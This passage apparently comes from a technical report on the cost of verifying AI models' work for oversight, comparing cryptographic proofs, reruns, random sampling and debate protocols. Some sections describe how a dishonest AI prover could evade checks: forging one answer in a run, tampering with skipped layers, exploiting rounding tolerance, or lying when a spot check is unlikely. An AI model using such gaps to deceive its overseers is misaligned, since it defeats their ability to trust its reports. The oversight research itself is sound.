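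| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

At Attestable's speed, 2,048 tokens would take about 39 seconds, about a twentieth of the time zkLLM needs, for a model more than twice as large. *Sable* (2026) reports a similar speed, 92 seconds for 4,096 tokens, after a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the model's weights.

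Proving still takes far longer than running the model. VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about a thousand times for a fine-tuning step, and Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times in their own runs. For inference with zkLLM, they measured 249 to 341 times on one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking a proof usually takes a few seconds or less, though one of VeriLoRA's proofs took 47 seconds.

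The slowdown comes partly from the arithmetic. AI chips multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems work in a finite field whose elements have about 256 bits, so a single multiplication becomes many. Other operations, such as turning a model's scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as multiplications and additions, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared beforehand.

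The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the final output. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The prover must then commit to all of this data. Committing to a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients and proving its value at a point can take a server processor 463 seconds.

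A proof can be impossible to run because it needs too much memory. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens took more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte GPU. When Xia and colleagues lengthened a small model's input from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the system RAM that DeepProve needed grew from 60 to 260 gigabytes.

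Long inputs take less time per token to prove. In the fine-tuning measurements, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length. A step with 64 tokens took 38 seconds to prove and one with 2,048 tokens took 253, so using 32 short steps to cover the same 2,048 tokens would have taken almost five times as long. A procedure designed to keep proving time low should therefore use a few long model runs rather than many short ones.

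Faster hardware will help, but published speeds can mislead when they cover only part of the work. Xia and colleagues describe a system that made one central part of the proof almost 8 times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because another part became the bottleneck. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proves replies from commercial model services, reports 2.04 seconds of GPU time for one component, not a full reply.

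Several of these systems, including zkLLM and VeriLoRA, use elliptic curves for their commitments. Guan and colleagues cite an October 2026 preprint with a subexponential algorithm for the mathematical problem that secures these curves, but the algorithm depends on AI-discovered results that they describe as still under review. Even if those results are correct, the algorithm may be far too slow to break the curves in use, and a proof only has to resist forgery until the verifier checks it. In oversight, though, the prover is the kind of system that might find a better attack before anyone else. Commitments based on hash functions avoid elliptic curves and need not be slower. Xia and colleagues found that using them on one block of a model cut proving time by about a third but made the proof about seven times as large. The two versions also used different number fields, which may explain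 part of the difference.

### Whether to prove, rerun or sample

Suppose a procedure contains 10,000 model runs of 2,048 tokens each. At zkLLM's speed, proving all of them would take about 2,230 GPU-hours and cost $6,700. At Attestable's speed, it would take about 107 GPU-hours and cost $320. If the 249-fold slowdown is typical, the same runs without proofs would take about nine GPU-hours and cost $27.

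An overseer with a copy of the model and a few GPUs should therefore just repeat the runs. A proof makes sense when the overseer isn't allowed to see the model's weights, or when hundreds of outside parties would otherwise each have to repeat the work to check the same result. A developer that supervises its own models on its own machines can run the fixed parts of the procedure itself, so it has no reason to ask an untrusted system to prove them.

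If even one full rerun would take too much compute, the verifier can treat each model run as a judgment query, with a trusted copy of the model as the judge, and repeat only a random sample. With a margin of 1 percent, 690 of the 10,000 runs would be enough. The verdict must then be robust to wrong answers from the model as well as from people. A single run that selects which documents everyone else will read could break that requirement.

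Sampling also requires the model to give the same output twice. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between machines. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. An honest record would then fail the check for the same reason it fails with an inconsistent human judge. The overseer must either use software that fixes the order of the calculations or accept outputs that nearly match, which gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat.

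Xia and colleagues describe a system that applies sampling to fine-tuning. It commits to the values that pass between blocks of the model and later reruns randomly chosen blocks on trusted hardware. Training took 11 to 36 percent longer, which is small compared with a thousandfold slowdown. But the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples of a model with 14 billion parameters. The overseer also has to trust the hardware's maker.

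*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of each run. The prover commits to the value of every artificial neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it, then moves to one of those and repeats until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons at random would work badly because, in the paper's experiments, differences between two models appeared mostly in the late layers, so most random checks would have missed them.

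This test always distinguished models that behaved very differently. It also caught several kinds of forged record, including ones that swapped the scores of possible outputs. But its theoretical guarantee covers only a prover that substitutes a substantially different model. A prover in an oversight protocol might instead change one "no" to "yes" in an otherwise correct run, and a capable one might find a forgery that the researchers didn't try. The method also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

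*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so an auditor can check all the layers or only some. A full proof would take about 14 minutes on one processor for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. An auditor short of time can check only the layers where errors matter most. Checking half of GPT-2's layers this way covered 65 percent of the model's measured sensitivity to errors, compared with 54 percent for a random half. A prover that knows which layers the auditor will skip can tamper with them, so Wang requires the auditor to keep the choice secret or accept a probabilistic check.

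Another cheap option is to prove something about the model instead of about each run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a developer commits to a model's weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations for one 512-token sequence took 131 seconds, so a 500-question test would take at least 18 GPU-hours, or about $55. An overseer who wants to replace human judges with a company's secret model could get a reliable error rate this way. The score doesn't show how the company trained the model, and it applies only to questions like those in the test.

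### The price of human judgments

For most procedures people could write, the expert's time will cost much more than the proof. The table shows the cost of uniform spot checks at $5 each, assuming the judge never contradicts herself. The last two columns apply the same checks to a training run that needs 10,000 labels, each a separate verdict.

| Robustness ε | One verdict, 13.5% chance of a miss | One verdict, 0.1% chance | 10,000 labels, 13.5% chance | 10,000 labels, 0.1% chance |
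|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $330 | $1 million | $3.3 million |
| 5% | $200 | $675 | $2 million | $6.8 million |
| 1% | $1,000 | $3,440 | $10 million | $34 million |

If every verdict depended on 5,000 judgments and experts made them all, 10,000 labels would cost $250 million. The protocol would cost much less, but its $10 million would still pay for 67,000 hours of work, or more than 30 people for a year. Each judgment may also take longer than two minutes. The criteria in *PaperBench* were meant to take an expert up to 15 minutes each, and at that rate every figure in the table would be 7.5 times as high. Inconsistent judgments would raise the cost further, since even a judge who changes her mind only 5 percent of the time may have to make several times as many checks.

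Training doesn't require a full check of every label, however. An overseer could check a random 5 percent of the verdicts and penalize the model heavily whenever a check finds a lie. With 40 judgments per checked verdict, the cost at ε = 5 percent would fall from $2 million to $100,000. A false claim would then have about a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, so the model would lose on average by lying once the penalty exceeded about 22 times its gain from an undetected lie.

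This replaces a guarantee about each verdict with a deterrent, and it works only if training teaches the model to avoid the penalty. Anchuri and colleagues also recommend their sampling method for provers that face penalties, or that answer so many queries that someone will eventually catch them. Human judges may, however, penalize an honest model by mistake. If the engineer wrongly contradicts an honest record, the model receives a penalty 22 times the normal reward for telling the truth, which could teach it to avoid claims that people find hard to judge.

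### How little of a debate the judge has to read

Debate could take much less work to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For a computation of s logic gates, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. The first log₂(s) bits identify the one gate that a debater disputes in the other's written-out computation, and the other three give that gate's value and its two inputs. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit.

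The judge can't reach a reliable verdict by reading many fewer bits. Each bit has two possible values, so a plan for reading k bits can reach at most 2^k − 1 different bits. If any of a million input bits could change the verdict, the plan must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 reads. Letting the judge read at random saves at most about three reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the number of reads stays this small for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. If the judge would normally have to do a long calculation on the transcript, the first debater writes out that calculation too, and the second points to a wrong step.

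For the contract, 5,000 judgments and the 4,999 "and" gates that combine them make about 10,000 gates, so the judge would read only 17 bits. The number of bits is a poor measure of human effort, however. One of the 17 might be the answer to "does clause 212 contradict the definition on page 3?", and to confirm it the judge would have to read both passages and think about them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how queries about human values or judgment would change the count.

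The count also leaves out the debaters' work. The first debater has to write 10,000 values for the contract, and the second has to find the wrong one. Only a debater with unlimited computing power can always find it. Writing out the judge's calculation also requires a description of how the judge decides. Nobody has such a description for a person, and a large language model is too opaque to yield a useful one.

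A fair estimate of the human cost of the contract debate is therefore $5, for one judgment. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the models. The debate also relies on one of the models being honest and able to find the bad clause.

### Paying for model calls

The debate protocol of Li and colleagues does not assume an honest opponent, but it has to be repeated to catch false claims reliably. For example, if a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of which rests on 99 judgments, and the sensitivity is 4 at both levels, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 16, and 47 debates catch it at least 95 percent of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgment. At $5 per judgment, the 47 debates cost $235, while making all 9,801 judgments would cost about $49,000.

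The prover gives 198 answers per debate. At 100 tokens each, this is about 20,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents per debate and $9 for all 47 debates. Even if the prover used ten times as many tokens to work out its answers, the human judgments would still cost more than the model. Three levels would require about 190 debates. Five would require about 3,100, which would cost $15,500 for the judgments and $1,500 for the model. Cheaper tokens would barely change these totals.

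Prover-estimator debate has the opposite problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the number of model calls in one debate, leaving out constant factors, by

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per step, d the number of levels, n the length of the question in bits and η the error that the guarantee allows. The factor 2^(3q) arises because the estimator in their proof keeps a separate probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

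Even a tiny case is expensive. Suppose a claim holds when most of its three subclaims are true, and the argument has two levels of subclaims, which gives a sensitivity of 1.5. For a question of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) and an η of 0.03, the formula gives about 14 billion calls. At 1,000 tokens per call, one debate would cost $140 million. The whole argument rests on nine judgments, which an expert could make for $45. With this η, the theorem guarantees only that the trained prover is right on more than half of all questions. Cutting the allowed error to a tenth would multiply the number of calls by a hundred.

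Nobody would run the estimator this way, and a trained one might need only one call per round, as in Guan and Hou's experiment. The formula is still a reason to keep steps small and arguments shallow. For an argument with 99 subclaims per step, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89. η also has to shrink as the argument gets deeper, so each further level multiplies the computation by more than the square of the sensitivity.

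### A budget for a robust task and a fragile one

The robust task is a version of the car maker example. An AI system has read 10,000 complaints and claims that most are about the brakes, and the company relies on spot checks only if the system counts at least 5,500 brake complaints. The system would then have to lie at least 500 times to support a false claim, a margin of 5 percent. The fragile task is the contract with 5,000 judgments, all of which must be favorable. In both cases, the prover uses about 10 million tokens to produce its record, which costs $100. The budget allows a 0.1 percent chance of missing a false claim and again assumes a consistent judge.

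| Method | Complaints: judgments | Complaints: cost | Contract: judgments | Contract: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges everything | 10,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| Random sample without a record | 2,750 | $13,750 | 4,995 | $24,975 |
| Plain audit of the prover's record | 135 | $775 | 4,995 | $25,075 |
| The same audit with a succinct argument | 135 | $775 | 4,995 | $25,075 |
| Debate with an honest, able opponent | 1 | $205 | 1 | $205 |

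For the complaints, almost all the savings come from the record and the threshold. The succinct argument adds less than a cent to the bill and saves nothing on a tally this simple.

Spot checks cost as much as full review at about 135 judgments. For a shorter list, such as a medical rubric with 30 criteria, it is cheaper to have an expert answer every question. If the engineer changes her answer 5 percent of the time, the audit needs about 1,230 checks and costs about $6,250. This is still less than half the price of a sample without a record, but most of the original advantage is gone.

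For the contract, the spot checks never break even, because finding one bad clause takes nearly the whole review. The table's price for full review is also an unrealistic comparison, because it assumes 5,000 separate judgments. A lawyer who reads the contract straight through sees each definition once and might finish in 20 hours for $3,000, about an eighth of that price.

The redesigned review, in which the lawyer judges the 200 serious questions herself and spot-checks the rest, is worthwhile only if it costs less than that figure. For a 0.1 percent chance of a miss, it takes about 370 judgments and costs $1,950 with the prover's record. If writing and testing the rules that separate serious questions from minor ones takes 80 hours and costs $12,000, the company recovers that money after 12 contracts. But if each judgment takes more than about three minutes, perhaps because the lawyer has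 to look up definitions elsewhere in the document, reading the whole contract is cheaper.

Debate costs $205 for the contract, including a second model to play the opponent, which is about $2,800 less than an ordinary reading. If an unnoticed bad clause costs the company $1 million, debate is the better choice only if it lets through fewer than about three more bad contracts per thousand than the lawyer would. To show that debate misses fewer than three in a thousand, the company would have to test it on about 1,000 contracts with known defects and have it miss none. The result would hold only for opponents like the one tested.
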